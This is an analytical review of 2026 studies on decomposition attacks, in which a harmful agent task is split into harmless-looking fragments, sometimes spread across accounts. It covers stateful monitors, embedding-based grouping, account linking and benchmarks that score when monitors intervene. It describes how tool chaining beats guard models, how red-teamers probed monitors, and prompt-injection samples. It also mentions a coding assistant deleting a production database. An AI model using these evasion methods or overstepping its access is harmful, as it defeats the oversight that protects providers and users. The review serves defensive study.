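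They are right to worry more generally that blocking individual unsafe actions may not make the whole task safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives the same warning. Checking early can also stop a bad plan before its first step copies or changes anything.

However, a plan check is limited to what the agent's plan contains. If an attacker divides the task outside the agent and sends the requests one at a time, each plan covers only one fragment.

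### Tool chains in AgentLAB

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of this kind on a larger scale. The benchmark contains 644 harmful tasks in 28 simulated environments and covers five types of attack. In one of them, tool chaining, an automated attacker carries out a decomposition attack one tool call at a time. The table compares tool chaining with intent hijacking, in which the attacker persuades the agent over several turns to do the whole task. Figures are attack success rates in per cent.

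| Agent | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Tool chaining, safety reminder | Tool chaining, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1 | 96.3 | 81.5 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 | 95.9 | 61.2 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 94.6 | 75.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 76.0 | 66.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 46.7 |

Tool chaining succeeded more often than intent hijacking against every agent, with an especially large gap of 46 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to safety training that teaches models to resist persuasion but not to recognise a harmful task when it is split into pieces. The attacker also had up to 20 turns for tool chaining and only seven for intent hijacking, so the extra turns may explain part of the difference.

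GPT-5.1 consistently refused the whole tasks when Jiang and colleagues used it to check the set, but this doesn't establish how often the other five agents would have refused them. The paper reports an average of 69.9% for GPT-5.1 across all five attack types, although the five rates it lists average 60.2%. The error doesn't affect the tool-chaining figures.

Neither defence stopped either attack. A safety reminder in the agent's instructions lowered the average success rate for tool chaining from 91% to 72%, and Llama Guard, which screened the prompts, lowered it to 54%. Against intent hijacking, the reminder cut the average from 56% to 24%, while Llama Guard cut it by only 3 points.

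A long chain gives a guard model many chances to interrupt, which may explain why Llama Guard did so well against requests that were supposed to look harmless. If it independently flagged 6% of requests and one flag ended the attack, it would stop 39% of eight-request chains, reducing a 91% success rate to about 56%. The attacker could reword a blocked request, so the actual flag rate may have been higher than 6%.

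A guard that flagged harmless requests equally often would interrupt 39% of harmless jobs of the same length. The comparison of defences reports only attack success rates, so it doesn't show how much ordinary work Llama Guard would have blocked.

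## Detecting a task spread over many sessions and accounts

The per-user buffer that Brown and colleagues tested can't combine the fragments if an attacker sends each one from a different account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, by some of the same researchers, describes a monitor that groups requests from all accounts. To test it, they built an attack in which a weak supervising model directed stronger agents that lacked the full context. The weak model had solved none of a set of hard security exercises alone, but it solved 36.7% to 40.0% of them by directing the agents.

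### From single requests to groups

First, a standard monitor, here the small OpenAI model GPT-4.1-mini, scores each request for suspicion. An embedding model then turns the request and its surrounding conversation into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each group of earlier requests, the monitor keeps a typical list, called the centre. It compares the new request's list $e$ with every centre $c_j$ and picks the closest group:

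$$j^{*} = \arg\max_j \; e \cdot c_j.$$

The product $e \cdot c_j$ is larger when the two lists are more alike. If the largest product is below a threshold, the monitor opens a new group.

Suppose each list has only two numbers. A question about the first shop's sales is (0.6, 0.8), the centre of a group of sales questions is (0.8, 0.6), and the centre of a group about opening hours is (1, 0). The question's dot product is 0.96 with the sales centre and 0.60 with the opening-hours centre. Only the first is above a threshold of 0.9, so the question joins the sales group, whichever account sent it.

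The monitor stores each group's most suspicious requests, without duplicates. It sends a group to a language model for review if the new request scores high, but not high enough for an outright refusal. It also does so if the group's highest scores add up to more than a set limit and enough of them exceed a minimum. For example, if three accounts each ask for one shop's figure and the requests score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, no single score would justify a refusal, but their sum of 1.1 would exceed a limit of 1.

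The reviewing model reads the new request alongside the group's most suspicious ones, then allows or refuses it. Its instructions are to give more weight to a pattern that recurs across sessions than to repetition within one session, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions a vulnerability.

The monitor has to do all this before the agent answers. Comparing a request with a limited number of centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and few requests go to the reviewing model. For about 99% of requests, the delay is close to that of a standard monitor.

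The method relies on fragments of one task having similar embeddings. The researchers argue that fragments inherit subtle features from their shared goal. Questions about three shops' sales would be easy to group, but Liao and colleagues' robotics questions might end up in three groups because they cover batteries, motors and sensors.

### Recall and false positives

The researchers mixed the attack conversations into records of coding agents and web assistants doing harmless work. They made two streams, one with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one and the other with a hundred (for example, 27,200 harmless and 272 harmful). A campaign is the full set of conversations that serve one harmful task, and it counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refuses anything.

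| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | stateful | 81.1–87.2 | 2.35–3.09 |
| 10 | standard | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 100 | stateful | 65.8 | 1.47 |
| 100 | standard | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | stateful, less strict threshold | 85.0 | 4.30 |
| 100 | standard, less strict threshold | 85.0 | 9.01 |

The standard monitor caught more than half the campaigns at every setting in the table, although the paper describes such monitors as structurally blind to distributed misuse. Some fragments must therefore have looked suspicious on their own, which breaks the condition that each fragment should be acceptable by itself. The gain from grouping is only the difference between the two monitors, 6 to 12 percentage points in the smaller stream and about 11 in the larger one.

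The test used only 50 attack tasks, so that 11-point difference amounts to five or six campaigns. The researchers repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless conversations, which reduces the effect of chance in the choice of conversations but not in the choice of attacks.

The standard monitor's drop from 75% in the smaller stream to 55% in the larger one probably reflects the stricter threshold rather than the extra traffic, because its score for a request doesn't depend on what other users send. The extra traffic did affect the stateful monitor. To catch about 85% of campaigns, it refused roughly 3% of harmless conversations in the smaller stream and 4.3% in the larger one, presumably because more harmless requests were grouped with the fragments.

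The false-positive rates may also be lower than they would be in a real service. The harmless traffic was mostly ordinary software and web tasks, but a real service also has customers who test their own systems for weaknesses. Their requests would look more like the attack, and the reviewing model's instructions include the caveat that the policy may block legitimate defensive work.

### Base rates

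At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor interrupted about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations. The stream contained only 272 harmful conversations, so even if the monitor had refused something in every one of them, only about 40% of the conversations it interrupted would have been harmful.

The true share of interrupted conversations that were harmful was lower, because the monitor missed a third of the campaigns and could catch each of the others with a single refusal. If the 272 conversations came from 50 campaigns and the monitor interrupted one conversation in each campaign it caught, about 33 of the 433 interrupted conversations, or 8%, were harmful.

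Precision falls as attacks become rarer. If a detector flags a share $r$ of harmful conversations and a share $f$ of harmless ones, and there are $n$ harmless conversations for every harmful one, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + nf}.$$

The next table uses $r = 65.8\%$ and $f = 1.47\%$. It favors the monitor, because 65.8% is the share of campaigns it caught, not the share of conversations. It also assumes that neither rate changes as traffic grows.

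| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Correct flags |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% |

If there were 10,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007%, less than 1/200 of the rate in the test, for half of its flags to be correct. The researchers say the monitor works best when a provider can first filter its traffic so that harmless conversations don't overwhelm the harmful ones.

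At the less strict threshold, grouping requests avoids interrupting many honest users. To catch 85% of campaigns, the standard monitor would interrupt about 2,450 of 27,200 harmless conversations, and the stateful monitor about 1,170. A provider that already accepts a standard monitor's false positives would therefore benefit from switching to the stateful one, even though most of its flags would still be wrong.

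The effect of a wrong flag depends on what the provider does with it. In this test, the monitor refused the request at once, which can stop an attack in progress but also interrupts honest work. A provider could have people review the flags instead. At five minutes each, 400 reviews would take about 33 hours, and a fast attacker might finish before anyone reviewed the flag on their request.

### Six testers with full access

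The researchers also organised a red-team exercise in which six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor over two months, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. The testers had full access to the safeguard. A dashboard showed them each request's suspicion score and group, and they could clear the monitor's memory or open new sessions. They could also work in isolated copies so that one tester's attempts did not affect another's.

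The targets were security exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve but weaker models generally could not, so that a successful attack would represent misuse uplift.

The exercise exposed two weaknesses, and the researchers responded by changing how the monitor groups requests and selects evidence for review. One was a high false-positive rate, caused by ambiguous requests staying in a group's memory for too long. The paper doesn't compare the early and final versions of the monitor on the same attacks, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

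The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers had not expected. The testers reused variants of the same attempt across sessions and identities, so the reviewing model had several versions to compare. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation, and 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which they tried to manipulate the reviewing model. These rates may be higher than a provider could expect in normal use. Six people produced all the attacks, so related attempts were probably easier to find than they would be among thousands of unrelated customers.

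### Retrieving requests with the same goal

Liao and colleagues designed a defence for fragments that have little vocabulary in common. An ordinary embedding model would place a question about robot batteries near other questions about batteries, not near a question about motors from the same task. They retrained a small embedding model on pairs of subquestions to place questions from the same task close together and questions from different tasks far apart. The provider keeps a bank of past queries. When a new query arrives, the embedding model retrieves the closest entries, and a general language model uses them and the new query to infer the most likely task and label it harmful or harmless.

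The researchers tested this on paraphrased queries, retrieving up to five entries for each. The table shows the percentage of harmful queries each reading model caught when given entries retrieved by the original embedding model, entries retrieved by the retrained one, or randomly chosen queries known to come from the same task. Precision is for the retrained embedding model.

| Reading model | Original retrieval | Retrained retrieval | Known same task | Precision, retrained |
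|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.7 | 58.5 | 62.3 | 95.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 91.2 |

Retraining raised recall by 4 to 8 points. Liao and colleagues conclude that retrieval matters more than the size of the reading model, and the largest reading model did have the lowest recall. But replacing the retrieved queries with ones known to come from the same task added only another 1 to 4 points. Every reading model still missed more than a fifth of the harmful queries, so better retrieval alone would probably not catch most of the rest.

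Precision would be much lower in real traffic. If half of the test queries were harmful, the figures for Qwen3-8B imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. At that rate, with a hundred harmless queries for every harmful one, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

In a separate test, Liao and colleagues hid the fragments among 50,000 real queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With the retrained model, the closest match to each test query came from the same task in 95.7% of cases. The figure fell to 77.2% after they added five similar queries with different goals for each test query.

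In the hardest version, which also included 24 competing tasks, the closest match was correct for only 51.3% to 62.2% of harmful queries, depending on the embedding model, compared with 88.0% to 95.7% of harmless queries. Large amounts of unrelated traffic therefore interfered with matching less than a few legitimate requests that resembled the fragments. The test covered only retrieval and did not measure a false-positive rate for real traffic.

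A wrong match could make an honest user's request look harmful by combining it with a stranger's. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and the privacy problems of storing and searching everyone's past queries. They present the method as a way to choose cases for closer examination, not as a complete defence.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the reading model to save time. The system uses no account data. It compares each request with the closest earlier request from any user and blocks the new one if the two appear to serve the same harmful goal. A second, unmodified embedding model detects near-repeats of earlier requests, and the system gives them the same verdict as the originals. This keeps it from treating a popular harmless question as a coordinated attack.

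TwinGate blocked at least one fragment in more than 76% of harmful tasks in the researchers' own data, with a false-positive rate below 0.2% per request. The online monitor's 1.47% false-positive rate is instead per conversation. If each harmless request had an independent 0.2% chance of being blocked, TwinGate would interrupt about 4% of harmless conversations with twenty requests each.

### Linking accounts

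Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, find that when a provider cannot link accounts, it cannot use request histories alone to block attacks reliably with little disruption. Their re-test of TwinGate fits this conclusion. In the shop example, three accounts that each ask for one figure might belong to one person who adds up the figures, or to three suppliers who each need one. The requests are the same in both cases, so analysing them more closely can't show which it is.

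Sun and colleagues want anyone who claims that a stateful defence works to report which requests it judges together and why that grouping should correspond to the people who combine the answers. They also want tests to include honest users who ask for the same things as the attacker. How common such users are on a real service is unknown, because public data don't show who shares answers with whom.

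The remedies they name either add evidence about who is behind the accounts or limit what an account can obtain. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the company's use of the first kind. Anthropic accuses three AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data, which is called distillation. It traced the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and other technical evidence, and in one campaign it also found shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Although this was not a decomposition attack, Anthropic likewise had to recognise one actor behind many accounts.

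Linking accounts isn't enough to stop the misuse, because new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned. The company has since strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It gives no false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how many honest customers its methods might wrongly link.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested how well a provider could detect distillation without such links. Khilar added simulated campaigns to real WildChat traffic and looked each week for groups of accounts with unusually similar requests. On 17 weeks of data not used in the design, three detectors caught a straightforward campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. However, the campaign's accounts made up at least 14% of those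 observed. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low.

The main obstacle was that honest users also act alike. Students ask about the same homework, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. In one test, honest groups running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. Khilar therefore recommends that people review the alarms before a provider acts on them.

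Repeated samples of the same traffic can make a detector look more reliable than it is. In one part of the study, the detector raised no false alarms in 960 samples of accounts. If the samples were independent, that would suggest a false-alarm rate below about 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, and accounts in the same week share trends and deadlines. Khilar therefore treats the weeks as the independent units and concludes only that the rate is below about 12%.

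Request analysis worked much better once some accounts were known. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method recovered 96% to 100% of the total. The test was favourable because the size of the campaign was known and the threshold was set with knowledge of the test data. The result still suggests that payment and network records could identify the first few accounts and request analysis could then find the others.

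Stronger identity checks would make it harder to open many accounts, but they would also burden honest users. OpenAI requires individuals who want less restricted help with security work to have a paid plan, extra account protection and a hardware security key. They must also pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Payment requirements and rate limits are less intrusive because they make each extra account more expensive or less useful without establishing who owns it. Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could let someone prove they meet a requirement without revealing their identity.

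### Limiting what an account can obtain

Scoped authorisation gives a user permission for a stated purpose instead of general access. OpenAI's Daybreak programme does this for cybersecurity by approving individuals and organisations for reduced refusals. These are off by default, and on supported products an approved user has to switch them on for a request. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or extend it to customers. The ban on resale matters for detection because the provider can't tell who receives the answers when one account serves many strangers.

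Such a programme mainly controls requests that the standard safeguards would refuse, so an attacker can still send fragments from a standard account. But it could help indirectly by giving security professionals, who are among the users most likely to be flagged by mistake, a separate route. The provider could then apply a stricter monitoring threshold to everyone else.

Authorisation can do more when it covers an agent's tools and files. In the shop example, the company could let each employee's agent open only the file for that employee's own shop. Someone who wanted the total would need access through three employees, and opening more sessions would not help. The company would have to make exceptions for people such as a regional manager who needs all three figures, but it could monitor their requests more closely than it could monitor the whole staff's.

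Where access can't be so narrow, Sun and colleagues suggest controlling the release of answers. The agent could hold back the third figure until someone had checked who received the first two. An honest supplier who asked for that figure would have to wait too.

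## Judging when a series of steps becomes harmful

The monitor for distributed attacks got credit for a campaign if it refused any one of the harmful requests, even the last, when the damage may already have been done. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi score monitors on both whether and when they intervene. They use single conversations that contain the whole attack, so they don't address the problem of linking accounts.

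### The harm window

The researchers look for harm in what the agent does, because a request causes no damage until the agent acts on it. They mark three points in each harmful conversation. The evidence onset, $E$, is the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful in itself. The goal onset, $O$, is the first in which it commits to the attacker's overall goal. The execution onset, $O_{\text{exec}}$, is the first tool call from that point on. The harm window is

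$$W = [E, O_{\text{exec}}].$$

A monitor flags any message whose suspicion score reaches a threshold. Only the first flag counts, and it scores 1 if it falls inside the window and 0 if it falls outside.

Suppose someone in the shop company's accounts department is allowed to know the total but not to share it before the results are published. They want customers to hear it early, and the agent doesn't notice.

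| Message | Sender | Content | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | asks for the three shops' figures | early |
| 2 | agent | gives them | early |
| 3 | user | asks for a newsletter that includes the total | early |
| 4 | agent | saves a draft | early |
| 5 | user | asks for the total to go on the staff noticeboard | early |
| 6 | agent | calls the tool that posts it ($E$) | timely |
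| 7 | user | asks for the newsletter to go to customers | timely |
| 8 | agent | says it will send it ($O$) | timely |
| 9 | agent | calls the mail tool ($O_{\text{exec}}$) | timely |
| 10 | agent | reports that the newsletter has gone | late |

The draft at message 4 doesn't open the window, because the labelling rules treat an unsent draft as preparation.

A flag at message 8 gets the same score as one at message 6, even though all the staff can see the total by message 8. The delay matters more in long windows. In the paper's own worked example, the window is 44 messages long, and the agent does several kinds of damage before the final step. A monitor that raised no flag until the second-last message would still get full credit.

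### Four sets of conversations

| Conversations | Number | What they help to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Split tasks, 582 harmful and 583 harmless | 1,165 | a monitor that flags any long job |
| Harmful split tasks with unrelated requests mixed in | 582 | a monitor that needs the harmful steps to be adjacent |
| Harmful split tasks that end in a refusal | 1,644 | a monitor that reacts to alarming talk, whatever the agent does |
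| Prompt injections, 1,881 obeyed and 947 ignored | 2,828 | a monitor that reacts to malicious text, whatever the agent does |

The split tasks came from an existing collection that contains only the user's requests. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google, wrote the agent's replies and invented the output of every tool.

For the mixed version, the researchers inserted a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with 50% probability. This hardly affected the monitors. With Gemma as the monitor, the share of first flags that fell inside the window changed by −5 to +3 percentage points, depending on the prompt.

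Each refusal version copies one of 548 harmful conversations up to a chosen point, where the agent declines to continue. Each conversation has three such copies, with the refusal at $E$, at $O$ or somewhere between. In the newsletter example, one copy would run to message 5, after which the agent would refuse to post the total. The original and the copy are identical up to the refusal, so they differ only in the agent's decision.

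The prompt injections make a similar comparison. The agent reads a hidden instruction in all 2,828 conversations but follows it in only 1,881.

### Detecting an attack without locating the harm

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations: 14 prompts for general models and three set-ups of guard models. The table shows four of the prompts, run on Gemma 4. AUC is the chance that a harmful conversation gets a higher score than a harmless one. The other columns are percentages of harmful conversations, with thresholds set to flag at most 10% of harmless ones.

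| What the monitor judges | AUC, split tasks | Caught | First flag in window | AUC, injections | First flag in window, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, without the history | 0.904 | 78.4 | 33.4 | 0.921 | 62.4 |
| The purpose of the tasks, from the whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6 | 16.6 | 0.521 | none |
| The agent's latest action, from the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94.3 | 43.3 | 0.985 | 94.9 |
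| Suspicious passages that a separate call has quoted | 0.953 | 93.2 | 49.5 | 0.990 | 90.0 |

The monitor that judged purpose had a slightly higher AUC on split tasks than the one that judged actions. Judging actions worked better on prompt injections, where the purpose monitor did little better than chance and flagged 63% of harmless conversations even at its strictest usable threshold. The purpose monitor gave high scores to the hidden instruction whether or not the agent obeyed it. A provider that doesn't know which attack to expect therefore has good reason to use a monitor that judges actions.

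Locating the harm was also much easier in the injections, because nothing suspicious happens before the hidden instruction arrives and the agent obeys it at once. In split tasks, suspicion builds up gradually, and each monitor placed its first flag in the window in at most half of the harmful conversations with Gemma. A larger model helped only a little. With the prompt about the latest action, going from a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters to one with 27 billion raised the score on the unmixed split tasks from 46.9% to 52.0%.

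AUC can be high even when timing is poor because it depends only on the highest score in each conversation, not on where that score occurred. Suppose a monitor gives message 3 of the newsletter conversation an 8 and message 6 a 9, and never gives a harmless conversation more than 4. It ranks the harmful conversation above every harmless one. But with a threshold of 5, its first flag comes at message 3, before the agent has done anything wrong. A threshold of 9 would move the flag to message 6, but the monitor would then miss any attack that peaked at 8.

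The timing results in the table are also optimistic, because the researchers picked the threshold for each monitor that gave the best timing on the test conversations themselves. In a stricter test, they fixed the threshold beforehand using a separate tenth of the harmless conversations. The next table gives those results for split tasks, again in per cent.

| What the monitor judges | Early | In window | Late | Never flagged |
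|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | 43.5 | 33.4 | 1.4 | 21.6 |
| Purpose of the tasks | 88.8 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Latest action | 74.0 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Quoted passages | 52.0 | 37.8 | 1.9 | 8.3 |

The latest-action monitor dropped from 43.3% to 21.4%, below the monitor with no history. This ranking held on average when the researchers repeated the procedure with 500 different samples of harmless conversations.

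Some of these monitors may time their flags no better than chance. The harmful conversations average about 36 messages and the median window is 10 messages, so a random flag would land inside the window very roughly 28% of the time. The paper gives no chance baseline, and this estimate is crude because it mixes a mean with a median. It still suggests that 21.4% is not evidence of any skill at locating harm, though 37.8% may be evidence of a little.

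*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compares the timing of a guardrail's alerts with chance. It studies coding agents that depart from their assigned task without an attacker splitting that task into steps. A guardrail with 847 fixed rules caught 86% of these agents. Among the agents it caught, only 23% of first alerts came between the first violation and three steps after it, compared with 24% for random timing. More than three quarters of its alerts came on harmless steps before the first violation.

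### Are early flags mistakes?

Much of the purpose monitor's poor score comes from a technicality. The monitor reads user messages as well as the agent's, and it often flags the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment. In the newsletter example, that request is message 5. Flagging it would keep the total off the noticeboard, but the flag gets no credit because the window opens at message 6. When Pramod and colleagues ignored all scores on messages the agent hadn't written, the monitor's best result rose from 16.6% to 41.0%.

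They also read 21 flags that had come more than one message too soon. Eighteen were for preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message, which the labelling rules exclude from the window. Two were for steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one flag had no good reason behind it. The monitors were therefore usually reacting to something real, and most of the early flags came from treating preparation as harm when the labels did not.

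Widening the window to include the four messages before $E$ raised the quoted-passages monitor's result, which was the best, from 49.5% to 63.3%. With 16 extra messages it reached 85.7%, but a window that long covers much of a typical conversation, so the result no longer measures timing well.

Other researchers set the threshold earlier. *DreamGuard* (2026) measures whether a guardrail intervenes before the first hazardous action, and reports 96.3% for its own system on one test set. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a window for intervention that runs from the first visible sign of risk to the last step where stopping still prevents the harm. Under either definition, a flag on the draft newsletter could count as a success.

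There is a reasonable case for preferring early flags, since each one in the tables was raised on a real attack and the 10% limit on false positives is supposed to protect everyone else. But the harmless conversations in the benchmark are ordinary multi-step jobs, so the limit may not show how often a monitor would stop someone in accounts who drafts the same newsletter the day before the results come out.

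The refusal versions show roughly how often monitors flag an agent that has done nothing harmful. When the agent refused at $E$, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations with most models. The purpose monitor flagged 82% to 99% on the nine models where it had a workable threshold. It also scored the refusal itself 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on most models, apparently because declining to help with fraud confirms that the conversation was about fraud.

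Whether these flags are errors depends on what the monitor is for. They are errors if its purpose is to stop harmful actions, because there was no harmful action to stop. But a monitor meant to find attackers may be right to flag a user who has just been refused, since Brown and colleagues' work on repeated refusals suggests that such a user is a reasonable suspect. Pramod and colleagues count the flags as false positives but accept that the request gives grounds for suspicion.

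A monitor can also intervene early by flagging most runs, safe or unsafe. Among the monitors Gu and colleagues compared, ShieldAgent failed to intervene in time in only 4.7% of unsafe runs and AgentDoG in 8.2%, but they flagged 65.3% and 58.7% of safe runs, respectively.

### What a late flag costs

Late flags were rare in the benchmark, at no more than 3% of harmful conversations for any monitor in the stricter test. They score zero, just as early ones do, although the consequences can be much worse. If the monitor flags message 4, someone has to check a draft, but by message 10 the customers already have the total. The company can still close the user's account and investigate, but it can't take the total back.

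Felicia and colleagues cite a coding assistant that wiped a start-up's production database in July 2025 after a series of actions that had seemed harmless. A monitor that flagged the deletion one step later would have been correct but of little use unless the company had a backup. How much a late flag matters therefore depends on what someone can still do about the harm, which a score based only on message numbers does not measure.

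A robotics study measured how much the chance of saving a failing run depends on the available remedy. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of simulated robots during their runs and restarted them from each saved point. In one setting, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which the robot had at least an even chance of success by carrying on. When the robot could also use a scripted recovery movement, 34 did. An alarm raised after the last such point could be accurate and still not save the attempt.

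False alarms also limited a detector's usefulness. When the only remedy was to restart, even a detector that spotted every failure instantly was worth using only if it interrupted fewer than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, depending on the setting. That figure doesn't carry over to office agents, since a leaked customer list does far more harm than a robot wasting a minute. But the benchmark's 10% allowance for false alarms looks generous by comparison. At a limit of 2%, Pramod and colleagues found no usable threshold in five of six combinations of monitor and attack type with Gemma.

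A monitor can ask for clarification as well as block or stay silent. Gu and colleagues trained theirs to ask once a risk becomes visible and to stop the agent at the last moment when the harm is preventable. In the newsletter example, it could ask at message 4 whether the results were public, then block the mail tool at message 9 if nobody had confirmed that they were. Answering would take an honest employee a few seconds. The training data labeled the last safe step, but in use the monitor has to work it out from the conversation so far.

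### Simulated agents and uncertain labels

The researchers gave Gemma the attacker's goal when it wrote the agent's replies, because they found single fragments too ambiguous to answer sensibly without it. A real agent in a decomposition attack isn't given the goal. The simulated agent sometimes acted on the goal too soon, and its messages may reveal more about it than a real agent's would. The invented tool outputs could contain similar clues.

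To check for a leak, the researchers regenerated 50 harmful conversations without showing Gemma the goal. The purpose monitor flagged 42 of the originals and 40 of the new versions. However, 34 of its 40 first flags fell on user messages, which were the same in both versions. The check is therefore weak evidence about monitors that judge the agent's own messages, where a leak would matter most.

The start of the window is also a matter of judgement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose $E$ for the harmful split tasks without seeing the stated goal or the existing label for $O$. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 conversations, so the timing scores exclude these. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol separately labelled 40 of the conversations and chose the same message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful. A monitor that flags the first doubtful step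 could therefore count as on time under one model's labels but early under the other's.

Claude also read each whole conversation before choosing, so it could have judged an early step by what came later. *MobileGrail* (2026), a project on agents that operate phones, also shows its labellers the complete record, but doesn't let them justify an early block with anything that appeared later.

The label for $O$, the end of the window, came with the original collection, and an audit found that it was placed too late in roughly 17% of conversations, often on a repeat of an action that had already done the damage. In those conversations, a flag raised after the first damaging action can still count as timely, so the true share of late flags may be higher than 3%.
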